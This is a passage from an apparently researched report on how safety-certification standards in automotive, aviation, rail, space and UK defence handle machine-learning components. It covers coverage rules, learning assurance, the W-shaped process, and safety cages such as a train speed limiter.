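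This result is for a favourable case, in which the researchers assumed that developers would use ML only for individual units and connect them with conventional code. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, so there are no separate units for lane detection or path planning. Any internal structure that emerges may change with the next training run. The rules on architecture then have as little to apply to as the rules on code, and the researchers recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs.

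However, the 40% figure is weaker evidence against the older rules than it seems. Salay and colleagues define an ML component as the trained model and do not assess the inference code that runs it. Annex A of TR 5469 lists many of the same techniques as applicable because it covers software libraries, so the two assessments can both be right.

The figure also seems to leave out language subsets. The later study by Salay and Czarnecki lists 83 methods, up from 75 in the first, but its unit-level groups still add up to 34. The difference of eight matches the number of coding guidelines, which include language subsets, strong typing and low complexity, so the first study probably did not count them. If so, the techniques it found inapplicable are likely mostly the standard's ten design principles for units, such as limited use of pointers and no recursion.

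In the later study, the researchers consider none of the eight coding guidelines directly relevant to a model, though low complexity, clear diagrams and naming conventions could make the model easier to interpret. They rate the applicability of the ten design principles as poor.

### Scoring the effect of two obstacles

The first count probably put too many black-box methods, including boundary-value analysis, in the category that needs no adaptation. To apply boundary-value analysis to the pump controller, a tester would try pressures just below and just above the limit. For a pedestrian detector, though, nobody can specify the boundary between images that contain a pedestrian and images that do not.

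Salay and Czarnecki therefore treated the lack of a complete specification and the difficulty of interpreting a model as separate obstacles. They calculated what share of the standard's methods would survive each one. For a given ASIL, *a*, the score is

*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) × *R*(*m*, *a*) ÷ Σ *R*(*m*, *a*),

where both sums run over all the methods, *m*, of one type. *C* is 1 if a developer can still use the method and 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it.

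The standard's four methods for handling errors illustrate the weighting, although the researchers did not score that group. At ASIL D, graceful degradation and parallel redundancy count for two points each, and static recovery and error-correcting codes for one each, for a total of six. If only parallel redundancy were unusable, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67. At ASIL A, the standard makes no recommendation on redundancy, so the score would stay at 1 without it.

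The researchers scored verification, which here means reviewing and analysing the design and code, separately from testing, which means running the program. They averaged the scores over the four ASILs, between which there was little variation:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

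An image network that detects pedestrians has both problems, a combination the researchers did not score. Their figures still limit the share of methods a developer could keep, provided that a method ruled out by one problem stays ruled out when both are present. For verification, the share is at most 0.26 and could be zero, because the methods that work on an opaque model may all need a specification. For testing, it is between 0.49 (0.52 + 0.97 − 1) and 0.52.

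These numbers are more precise than the judgements behind them. The researchers used their own judgement to decide whether each method was us, and they did not publish the individual ratings with the scores. Some of their decisions are open to dispute. For example, their clause-by-clause review calls the back-to-back test, which compares a design model with the code made from it, inapplicable to ML components. But running a trained network and its converted version on the same images is an obvious way to find conversion errors. The verdict makes sense only if the trained network is the finished implementation.

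The score also does not measure how many faults each method finds. If inspection finds far more faults than data-flow analysis, losing inspection matters more than their weights reflect. The scores do not cover language subsets or most complexity rules, because coding guidelines and design principles count as neither verification nor testing.

The broad pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because it would hold even if a few disputed ratings changed. Reviewers need something they can read and testers need to know the correct output, and a trained image network makes both difficult.

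### Rules stated by their intent

Salay and colleagues propose that the standard specify a technique's purpose and required maturity instead of its details. For example, the rule on variable names exists to prevent confusion that might hide a bug. The standard could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let the developer choose ones that suit the technology. This would also help programmers who use functional or logic languages, since the current rules assume imperative languages such as C.

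Stating the intent behind each rule helps with some of the rules discussed earlier but not others. A network with a fixed sequence of layers uses a predictable amount of memory, so it fulfils one purpose of the ban on recursion. But nobody can read and understand millions of weights as they can a short routine, and rewording the limit on length would not change that. Stating the intent is still useful because it shows which purposes a developer can meet by other means and which remain unmet.

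The drawback is that an intent is much harder to audit. A checking tool can list every reused variable name in seconds, and any two assessors will get the same list. But if a developer submits heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the detector, one assessor may accept them as a technique that increases clarity, while another may object that they don't explain why the network produced its output. Developers who are short of time then have an incentive to seek out the more lenient assessor.

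The word "accepted" also implies a consensus, and Salay and Czarnecki wrote in 2018 that most good practices in ML engineering had yet to achieve one. Setting objectives does not by itself solve the problem either, because DO-178C already works largely through objectives, and a neural network has difficulty meeting them from DAL C upwards.

The 2018 study goes further than the call for intents by working through the clauses of the standard and drafting replacements. Its main results for a trained model are as follows:

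| Requirement in ISO 26262 | Verdict | Replacement or addition |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines, including language subsets | Generally inapplicable | A preference for models that people can interpret |
| Design principles, including no recursion | Inapplicable | No generally accepted equivalent |
| Complete specification of each unit | Impossible for tasks such as recognising pedestrians | The strongest possible partial specification, plus a specification for the data |
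| Structural coverage | Inapplicable as written | Similar measures designed for models, with any new tests meeting the data specification |
| Tests based on requirements | Applicable as far as the partial specification goes | An analysis of why each test passed or failed |
| Range checks and error-correcting codes | Applicable | None needed |

Much depends on the partial specification, a set of formal conditions that every input and its output must satisfy. Some conditions are necessary, such as that any object the detector reports as a pedestrian must be less than eight feet tall. Others are sufficient, such as that an upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected, should count as a pedestrian. A third kind, called an invariant, is that the output should stay the same when the input is changed in a particular way. If *F* is the detector and *g* moves the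 contents of an image *I* one pixel to the right, the condition is *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*).

Such conditions can apply to every possible image, but they can also be very weak. A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the height condition, because it never reports anything too tall, and it satisfies every invariant, because its output never changes. It fails only the sufficient condition, which is the hardest to write because it requires definitions of a head, an arm and a leg, and these are as hard to specify as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge this difficulty and suggest describing the body with a wire-frame model that software can fit to an image, although part of that model would come from training.

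The requirement to analyse why a test passed is also difficult to meet. A detector might recognise pedestrians in the test images by the pavement beneath them and then miss somebody crossing the road. Discovering this requires some insight into how the model works, so the replacement rule depends on overcoming the same obstacle that made the original rules unworkable.

ISO has since taken a broadly similar approach. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262, which continues to apply to conventional hardware and software. For the trained model, it adds requirements for safety properties, data sets, verification and monitoring in service, and calls for developers to combine the evidence in an assurance argument. As a publicly available specification, it ranks below a full international standard. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 contains no rules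 specific to trained models, and ISO is still preparing a third edition.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed learning assurance, the most detailed replacement for inspecting a model's design. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA's definition of learning assurance as planned and systematic work to establish, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and cope with new or slightly altered inputs.

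EASA thus still relies on rigorous development, as the older rules do, but applies that rigour to different work. Conventional safety standards arrange development in a V. Developers move down one side from requirements to design and code, then up the other, testing the code, the design and finally the requirements. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed neural networks for aircraft, extended the V to a W in a joint 2020 report.

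In the W-shaped process, developers first write requirements for the ML function and use them to set requirements for its data. They collect, label and check the data, then design, train and verify the model. This completes the first V. In the second, they convert the model into a program for the aircraft's computer, check that the conversion has not changed the model's performance, and verify the program against the original requirements.

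According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, DO-178C still applies unchanged to the software that implements the model, as does DO-254 to electronic hardware. Safety assessment of the whole system also stays largely the same. The new activities apply to the data, the training and the weights. The developer provides evidence of data quality and of the model's performance on an independent set of examples, in place of the conventional design that a reviewer would have inspected.

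Tracing also works differently for trained models. Under DO-178C, a reviewer at the higher levels can start with a line of code and find the requirement that explains why it is there. Under EASA's guidance, a reviewer can start with a version of the model and find the data and training run that produced it. This helps an engineer find mislabelled images after an error and confirm that the installed model is the one the developer tested. But it does not show which requirement any of the weights serves. Tracing code to requirements gave some protection against unintended functions, and tracing a model to its data does not replace that protection.

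EASA also asks for measurable limits on how much worse the model might perform on new data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple limit of this kind. For *n* independent test images, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). To be 95% confident that the difference is no more than one percentage point, a developer needs about 18,400 images. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many.

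The calculation is valid only if the test images represent conditions in service and the developer has not used them to improve the model. The test result alone does not establish either condition, so EASA has good reason to regulate how developers collect data and keep the data sets separate. The new process rules therefore have a clearer justification than many of the old ones.

EASA will initially require that training use labelled examples and finish before the model enters service, and it will not accept ML components at DAL A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers may not assign a lower level to a component simply because it is part of a larger system. This could affect designs that build a DAL C function from two DAL D networks, depending on how strictly EASA interprets it.

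### The draft aviation standard and the FAA's objection

The SAE and EUROCAE committee is turning learning assurance into an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard's basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. The standard adds a layer between ARP4754B, which covers whole systems, and the existing standards for individual pieces of software and hardware. In its slides, the committee stresses that the new standard leaves the existing ones unchanged. On implementation, then, those who want the rules rewritten and those who defend the old rules have reached much the same position.

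They differ over the conversion from the trained model to the program in the aircraft. Under the draft, compliance with DO-178C does not by itself establish that the program matches the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a developer cannot verify the match by checking each piece of software or hardware separately, because components that are each correct may together give a result slightly different from the model's. The developer therefore has to compare the program with the model after integration.

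The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The characteristics it considers important include how closely outputs match expected outputs, the likely error on new inputs, the confidence in that estimate, the effect of small changes to the input, and whether the data covers all valid inputs. It expects a developer to set requirements for these characteristics and show that the installed system meets them.

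This objection also challenges the reasoning behind the older standards. A trained model, unlike most ordinary code, comes with a measured error rate, so relying mainly on the process again seems odd. But an assessor has to look at the process to judge the test data behind that rate. The two kinds of evidence depend on each other, and a standard that dropped either would be weaker.

The FAA has approved a compliance method for one neural network without waiting for new rules. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. The pilot makes the decision, and the function is at DAL D. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the details of its training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how to show compliance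 with existing requirements, and the FAA required the same rigour as for conventional software. Cofer, who co-wrote the account of the project, works for Collins. The case shows that an authority can accept new kinds of evidence under existing rules for a function of low criticality. It offers little guidance for functions where a wrong output could do serious harm.

Neither the industry standard nor the European rules were in force by early December 2026. A first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. At that time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting scheduled for 7 December. The supporting information and worked use cases have a target of the end of June 2027, so developers may have the standard for six months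 before the examples.

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents them as aviation's response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements. The rules cover systems that assist or cooperate with people, and set general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists the expected evidence, which includes robustness tests, version control and checks on how representative the data is. EASA says it includes the data because a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and training that produced it.

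The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to publish its responses and planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA's latest guidance, a draft from June, goes beyond the first edition of ED-324, which covers only supervised training on a fixed set of data. The draft also covers reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a person present.

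That edition also covers nothing above DAL C, so developers cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment assigns to DAL A or B. The committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for those levels. DO-178C requires MC/DC only at DAL A, so the committee has not yet had to decide what, if anything, should replace MC/DC for a trained model.

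## The view that machine learning should be kept out of safety functions or bounded by conventional software

Some engineers would rather restrict where developers use trained models than rewrite the rules for them. They argue that if a component cannot meet the rules for a safety function, developers should give that function to one that can, and use machine learning only where its mistakes cannot hurt anyone.

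This view rests on caution, and it applies even to a network that performs well in tests. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends a precautionary approach when there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. It also points out that adding AI makes a system more complex, which can reduce its integrity, especially when engineers later modify the system.

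### What the standards advise against

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of software architecture techniques. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and advises against the technique at higher levels. The post treats this as guidance on AI in general. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and describes AI as previously "forbidden" in an industry under the standard.

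The entry is narrower than that, because it concerns fault correction, which is what a system does after something has gone wrong. A pedestrian detector does not do this. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) links the entry to dynamic reconfiguration, in which software changes itself while running. An objection to such changes has little force against a network with frozen weights. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the entry is under review.

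CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, is much more direct. It advises against AI and machine learning in the software architecture at every SIL:

| Technique | Basic integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fault correction (IEC 61508-3:2010) | No such level | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| AI and machine learning (EN 50716) | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
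| External safety monitor (EN 50716) | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Diverse programming (EN 50716) | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Even here, a developer may use a technique that is "not recommended" but must record the reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a document it refers to. The standard also lists approved combinations of techniques, which an assessor must accept as valid if the developer applies them correctly. None of them includes machine learning, so a developer who wants to use it depends on the assessor's judgement. The risk that the assessor will reject it may deter a commercial project.

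An annex describes four problems that the committee is not confident anyone can solve with existing methods or those under development. Salay and Czarnecki also raised two of them about road vehicles: incomplete training data and a structure that reviewers cannot analyse. The other two are that it is hard to check whether the model has learned the correct function, and that a small change to a picture can completely change how the model classifies it.

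Under the annex, if a trained function has a SIL, the software of both the model and the training algorithm would have to follow EN 50716. Taken literally, this includes the training program, which usually relies on general-purpose libraries that were not written to a railway SIL. This condition alone would probably rule out many existing models.

### The 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716

In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to clear up misunderstandings about these provisions, and members had until 26 June to respond. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), the opening pages of the draft, describes the amendment as clarifications and guidance, with no new technical requirements. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue page that reproduces much of the draft, gives a planned publication date of 25 April 2027. It also says the committee is not relaxing the provisions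 because standards for verifying machine learning in fields such as railways are still at an early stage.

The ratings therefore stay as they are. The main clarification is that the architecture table is meant for functions that run in service and does not apply directly to support tools, writing source code or preparing application data. An engineer may use a language model to draft code for an interlocking, as long as the code goes through the usual checks. Under the draft, developers should record the versions of any changing models and data behind such tools, and plan how to reproduce their results if a cloud service changes or closes. The draft also drops the 2023 annex's claim that only industries without rigorous software verification had integrated machine learning into their products.

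Reviewers can read generated code and apply the coding rules to it, whatever its source, but they cannot do the same with a network's weights. This difference is consistent with the argument for keeping networks out of safety functions.

### Ways to confine a model

A developer can keep a neural network out of a safety function and still use it in the same machine. Engineers had ways to contain untrusted software long before they worried about neural networks, and EN 50716 recommends two of them, the recovery block and the safety bag, at every SIL. In a recovery block, the program runs its primary routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program undoes any side effects and runs an alternative routine. A safety bag is an external monitor on an independent computer, written to a different specification. It only has to ensure that the main computer's actions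 are "safe, not necessarily correct".

ISO/IEC describes similar architectures for AI, including one that pairs the model with a conventional fallback and a switch. A detector monitors the model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and switches control to the fallback if something looks wrong. The fallback may be a simpler controller or a null action such as cutting the power, and it can perform worse than the network as long as it is safe. The difficult part is detection. Simple range checks on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, because an image of something new can have ordinary pixel values. The model's confidence is also unreliable, since classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

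A supervisor avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't need to establish whether the model is right. This conventional function works out which outputs are safe and restricts the model to them. For machines with momentum, control engineers can use barrier functions, which identify states from which no permitted command will carry the machine into danger.

Developers can also run several models in parallel and combine their answers by voting. They can vary the training data, labelling rules, sensors, hardware and development teams to make the models fail on different inputs.

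ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, calls the protective software around a model a safety cage. It recommends against using one ML instance to compensate for another ("Do not mitigate ML with more ML"). ISO/IEC, however, accepts a monitor built with AI if the developer can justify its independence from the model.

The objection applies to opaque models, not to all AI. ECSS cites a 1991 paper by P. Klein on Elektra, a railway interlocking whose safety bag was an expert system, which applies explicit rules. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Peter Ladkin (2024) notes that standard verification techniques mostly work for this older, symbolic kind of AI.

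### A speed limiter around a learned controller

A train might have a learned controller that sets the power and brakes to save energy and keep to the timetable. In this example, the hazard is that the train runs past the point where it must stop, and preventing this is a SIL 4 function. A conventional limiter sits between the controller and the train's motors and brakes, and several times a second it calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before that point.

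If the train brakes at a guaranteed rate *b* after a delay τ, stopping from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*τ + *v*²/2*b*. Setting this equal to the available distance *d* gives the highest permitted speed:

*v* = √(*b*²τ² + 2*bd*) − *b*τ.

With a braking rate of 0.8 m/s², a delay of two seconds and 400 metres to go, the limit is about 85 km/h. If the controller could still be accelerating at 0.5 m/s² during the delay, the limit falls to 82 km/h. ISO/IEC says more generally that a monitor must act early enough for the system to reach a safe state despite its inertia.

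The limiter passes on the controller's commands until the train exceeds the limit, then cuts the power and applies the brakes regardless of those commands. It never uses the weights or evaluates whether the controller is driving the train well.

Morikawa and Matsubara explain how such a design divides the safety requirements. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, the developer can treat the ML component as unrelated to safety and develop the monitor to the SIL or ASIL originally assigned to that component. For the train, the division would look like this:

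| Software | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller and its inference code | Basic integrity | The limiter blocks its dangerous commands |
| Limiter | SIL 4 | It prevents the hazard |
| Measurement of speed and distance | SIL 4 | A wrong measurement produces a wrong limit |
| Control of the brakes | SIL 4 | The limiter depends on it to stop the train |
| Memory and timing protection | SIL 4 | It keeps faults in the controller from disturbing the limiter |

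The SIL 4 parts are ordinary programs, so all four families of software rules work as intended. The limiter might brake if the speed is too high, the speed reading is invalid or the distance is out of date. Four tests achieve MC/DC for that decision, and each can come from a requirement that a reviewer can read. The calculation is short and needs no recursion or dynamic memory. A checksum can protect the stored braking rate, whose value an engineer can check.

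Developers need evidence that the controller and the limiter are separate. CENELEC requires them to manage every software component at the highest safety integrity level present unless they can show that the lower-level components do not interfere with the higher-level ones. The evidence should cover timing, data access, information exchange and shared hardware. If the two programs share a computer and a bug in the inference code can overwrite the stored distance or make the limiter run late, the developer would have to manage the network as SIL 4 software, a level at which the standard advises against machine learning. Running the programs on separate computers makes the evidence much easier to produce.

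Even with good separation, the controller's quality affects safety. Suppose the limiter fails on one demand in 10,000. If the controller drives too fast once a year, the train will overrun about once in 10,000 years. If it does so ten times a day, the expected time between overruns is less than three years. TR 5469 would place such a controller at usage level C.

### Supervisors that need perception

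The limiter is simple because the signalling system supplies the distance to the stopping point, but that system does not detect a person who has stepped onto the track. If a neural network has to supply that distance and misses the person, the limiter will allow a speed that is far too high, even though its calculation is correct. The network is then part of the SIL 4 measurement, so the developer again has to justify using machine learning in a safety function.

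A designer can sometimes do without object recognition by using a simpler measurement. A laser scanner can detect that something is close without identifying it, so a warehouse robot that stops for any object does not need a pedestrian detector. The robot in TR 5469 gets its distances from a neural network, which keeps the network in the safety function even though conventional software stops the motor. A conventional scanner could measure those distances instead. Doing without recognition is harder on a fast road, where a car that braked for every plastic bag would endanger the traffic behind it.

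The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 illustrates the problem. In Ladkin's account, an experimental Uber vehicle detected the woman and her bicycle but kept changing its classification of them in the five seconds before it hit her. A monitor that responded to any object in the vehicle's path would not have depended on the classification. Volvo, the vehicle's manufacturer, had fitted an automatic braking system, but it was switched off in favour of Uber's own, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. The account does not establish that Volvo's system would have prevented the death.

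### Several models instead of one

When a function needs perception, developers may use redundant networks. Morikawa and Matsubara propose at least three, which differ either in design and training data or in the kind of input they take. They apply reasoning from ISO 26262's treatment of hardware, which requires no safety measures against three or more faults that occur independently.

As with the two networks that read runway signs, the benefit depends on how many errors the networks share. Suppose each of three networks misses one pedestrian in a hundred, and the system follows the majority. If the misses are independent, the majority misses a pedestrian with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* is 0.01, or about one pedestrian in 3,400. If all three networks share a tenth of their misses, the majority misses about one in 800.

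ISO/IEC suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks do not share failures. But a simulation can test only the conditions its designers included, and the networks may share a weakness under other conditions.

Morikawa and Matsubara also acknowledge that, apart from ISO 26262's ASIL decomposition, they know of no method that would let redundancy lower the safety integrity level assigned to the ML component. Each network may therefore need the safeguards against systematic failures that the original level requires. Voting may well reduce errors, but it does not give an assessor a way to inspect the networks.

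### The cost of a cautious monitor

A monitor that stops the machine whenever it detects something unusual will sometimes stop it unnecessarily. If it wrongly rejects one camera image in 100,000 and the camera takes ten images a second, it will cause a false stop about every three hours. The designer could require three rejections in a row, but successive images are so similar that the monitor may wrongly reject all three. Waiting for three rejections also leaves less distance in which to stop.

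Conservative limits reduce performance in a similar way. If the designer of the train's limiter halves the assumed braking rate to allow for wet leaves, the permitted speed at 400 metres falls from about 85 to 62 km/h. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which leaves the developer paying for a neural network that adds no benefit.

Some machines cannot simply stop. The ECSS handbook gives the example of a lunar lander that uses a machine learning model to estimate its distance from the surface. The lander crashes if it fires its boosters too late, whereas firing them too early wastes fuel but may leave time to recover. The handbook suggests running a conventional estimate alongside the model. If the two disagree, the software can check whether the incoming data resembles the training data before choosing between the more precise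 model and the coarser conventional method. This gives the lander a fallback, but the choice depends on detecting unfamiliar data, which is difficult.

The handbook also warns that switching to a fallback can take a system through other unsafe states. It excludes all software in the highest criticality category. ECSS considers the cage necessary for now, but expects better verification methods to allow some AI functions to work without one.

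### Controllers that adapt in service

Engineers can confine a model only if they know where it ends and the conventional software begins. TR 5469 separates the model, which holds the knowledge, from the algorithm, which uses the model to produce a result and which existing standards can often cover. Ladkin argues that this division does not describe adaptive controllers, which NASA was testing in aircraft in the 1990s.

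In 1989, a DC-10 lost all its flight controls, and the crew had to steer with the engines. NASA later equipped an MD-11 with a neural network that translated the pilot's normal control inputs into changes in engine thrust. In the early 2000s, NASA flew the NF-15B, a modified fighter with an adaptive system meant to let the pilot fly normally even after the aircraft lost some control surfaces.

In Ladkin's diagram of adaptive control, the model represents the current state of the aircraft and its surroundings. The controller that uses this information corresponds to TR 5469's algorithm, but it contains its own neural network. It also sends commands to the control surfaces or engines, where a mistake can cause an accident, so a developer could hardly treat it as an ordinary software library.

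The disagreement is partly about terminology. If "model" means a network's structure and weights, a controller with frozen weights fits TR 5469's description fairly well, with the inference code as the algorithm. Ladkin notes that TR 5469's list of definitions includes neither "model" nor "algorithm", so the confusion is understandable. His criticism is stronger for a controller that continues to learn in flight, because the learning algorithm changes the controller after the developer has tested it, which may undermine the test evidence.

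Ladkin concludes that any safety function has to sit between the adaptive controller and the actuators, the devices that carry out the controller's commands. The train's speed limiter and the supervisor in TR 5469 both sit there. TR 5469's advice on where to put the supervisor is therefore sounder than its division into model and algorithm.

The NF-15B also illustrates a difficulty with supervisors. Engineers can work out a safe range of commands in advance for an undamaged aircraft. After battle damage, the commands that keep the aircraft flying may lie outside that range, and the supervisor could block them when the pilot most needs them. To adjust the range, the supervisor would have to determine how the damaged aircraft now responds, which is much the same problem NASA had given the neural network. The test flights still had a human pilot on board and took place over almost empty desert.

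## The view that a safety argument should decide which rules apply, and how defence standards use it

Some engineers would rather decide which software rules apply project by project than have a committee keep the rules, rewrite them or advise against machine learning before it has seen the system. Under this approach, the developer argues that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, and follows a rule such as MC/DC where that supports the argument. Where a rule adds nothing, the developer explains why and offers other evidence. An independent assessor then judges whether the argument holds.

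Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has bought software in roughly this way since the mid-2000s, after trying the opposite approach.

### From a list of techniques to a safety case

In the 1990s the Ministry of Defence (MOD) told suppliers in some detail how to write safety software. Issue 2 of its Def Stan 00-55, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), applied only to software, and the resulting evidence went into the safety case for the whole system. Escher Technologies, which sells tools for formal methods, says the standard called for formal specification and design, structured design, static analysis and dynamic testing. A formal specification states in mathematical notation what the program must do, so that a tool can help prove that the code does it. This was mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. At lower SILs, a supplier could justify leaving some techniques out.

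Def Stan 00-55 also included several of the familiar rules. LDRA's *Testing safety-critical software for the Def Stan 00-55 standard*, a sales document that matches a tool's features to the standard's clauses, mentions language subsets, strong typing, module size and discouraging global variables. For coverage, it lists statements, branches and "linear code sequences and jumps", which are straight runs of code together with the jump that ends them, and adds that a project might need MC/DC.

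Nobody can define a pedestrian formally, so a pedestrian detector could not have met the requirement for a formal specification. The standard would have excluded such a detector at SIL 3 and 4 without mentioning machine learning.

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) declared Def Stan 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005 and left software to its general safety standard, Def Stan 00-56. Issue 4 of that standard, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), required a safety case that was "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. The argument had to be proportionate to the risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. Contractors could depart from a clause, but had to list each departure in a compliance matrix and give reasons. The MOD would agree to drop or replace a requirement only if this harmed neither the system's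 safety nor the evidence for it.

The condition about evidence is important for software rules because a contractor who stops measuring coverage does not change the program but may remove one of the reasons for trusting it.

Menon, Hawkins and colleagues write in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that the new standard stated what the MOD required but not how to achieve it. Many project teams struggled without guidance. The Chinook Mark 3 helicopter team, for example, had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The MOD had expected Def Stan 00-56 to supply guidance on software, but this "proved elusive" despite several attempts, according to Jolliffe's *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014). The obsolete Def Stan 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, and the MOD decided to reissue it.

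The downloads show that people wanted more detailed instructions, but they don't show that the instructions made software safer. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether there was an empirical basis for preferring either kind of standard and reached no definitive conclusion. The case for using a safety argument to choose the rules therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what each approach can and can't do.

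### What the reissued standards ask for

The reissued standard, now numbered 00-055, takes a different approach from the 1997 version. Its fifth issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), covers software and programmable hardware, which it calls "programmable elements". Its drafters wanted it to apply to every current and emerging technology, though they concede in a note that they are unlikely to achieve this fully. For a technology the standard doesn't cover, the contractor must propose how to make up the shortfall, and the project's safety committee must agree to the proposal.

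The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), which covers munitions and explosives, reproduces the standard's six objectives. The supplier must:

- define safety requirements for the programmable element
- preserve their intent when breaking them down into more detailed requirements
- demonstrate that the element satisfies them
- identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including in the generation and use of data
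- establish confidence in proportion to the element's contribution to risk
- address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour

None of these objectives mentions a programming language, a coverage measure or a limit on complexity. The objective on data is broad enough to include weights and camera images. The objective on adaptive behaviour clearly applies to a controller that learns in service, but is less obviously useful for a network with frozen weights.

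Detailed rules still apply through the "open standard" that governs development. The supplier and the MOD should agree on this standard, in practice usually a civil one, before signing the contract. The code of practice lists three that the MOD has already adopted, in order of preference: the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, DO-178B or DO-178C with ARP4754, and DO-254 for electronic hardware. A supplier who agrees to IEC 61508 takes on its tables of techniques, including those on language subsets, module size and coverage. Whether any such rule binds an ML component therefore depends largely on the contract and on how the parties interpret the civil standard.

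A supplier may propose a different standard, perhaps one written for machine learning, but an independent evaluator must then assess the proposal. Suppliers who follow the MOD's instructions for one of the three adopted standards can skip this assessment, which gives them a reason to choose standards written without machine learning in mind. The MOD lists only the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so a supplier who wanted to use the technology classes in the next edition would probably need an evaluation until the MOD updates its instructions.

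The code of practice dates from February 2026 and doesn't mention machine learning. In line with the thinking behind the older standards, it describes a rigorous development process as the "only viable method" of mitigating hazards from bugs, because testing can reveal bugs but can't prove there are none. The MOD now uses safety arguments at the top level of its standards but still relies on prescribed processes at the lower levels.

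Part 1 of Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires a contractor who uses another standard to ensure that that standard's safety requirements are equivalent and that it produces equivalent evidence. The contractor must write extra requirements to fill any gap. The drafters also changed every "should" in this part to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. The contractor can therefore no longer treat some requirements as optional, though the contract can still remove those that don't apply.

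### What JSP 936 adds for AI

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive for its AI projects. The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. Its definition of software covers program code, operating procedures, documentation and "all relevant data", so a developer cannot exempt a file of weights from the rules by calling it data rather than code. The developer still has to decide what kind of evidence the weights need.

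The directive also addresses the loss of traceability that researchers encountered when they tried to certify a network under DO-178C. Where engineers can break a high-level requirement down into detailed ones, they should document and trace these as usual. Where training produces the behaviour instead, they must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. This applies the idea of stating a rule by its purpose to a single project. The directive doesn't explain how to make the demonstration convincing.

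Its treatment of the four families of software rules is uneven:

| Rules | What JSP 936 contains | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coverage | Evidence might include coverage of the operating conditions, the requirements and the internal structure of the algorithm or model | Should |
| Language subsets | Plans define the coding standards that the project will use | Typical planning objective |
| Data protection | Developers record where data came from, keep training, test and verification data separate, and control versions | Must |
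| Complexity control | Excessive complexity can make assurance riskier | Left to judgement |

The strictest provisions concern data. Unlike most older data protection rules, they also cover how the developer obtained the examples. The provision on coverage includes the model's structure but specifies neither a measure nor a percentage, so it cannot settle a dispute about MC/DC.

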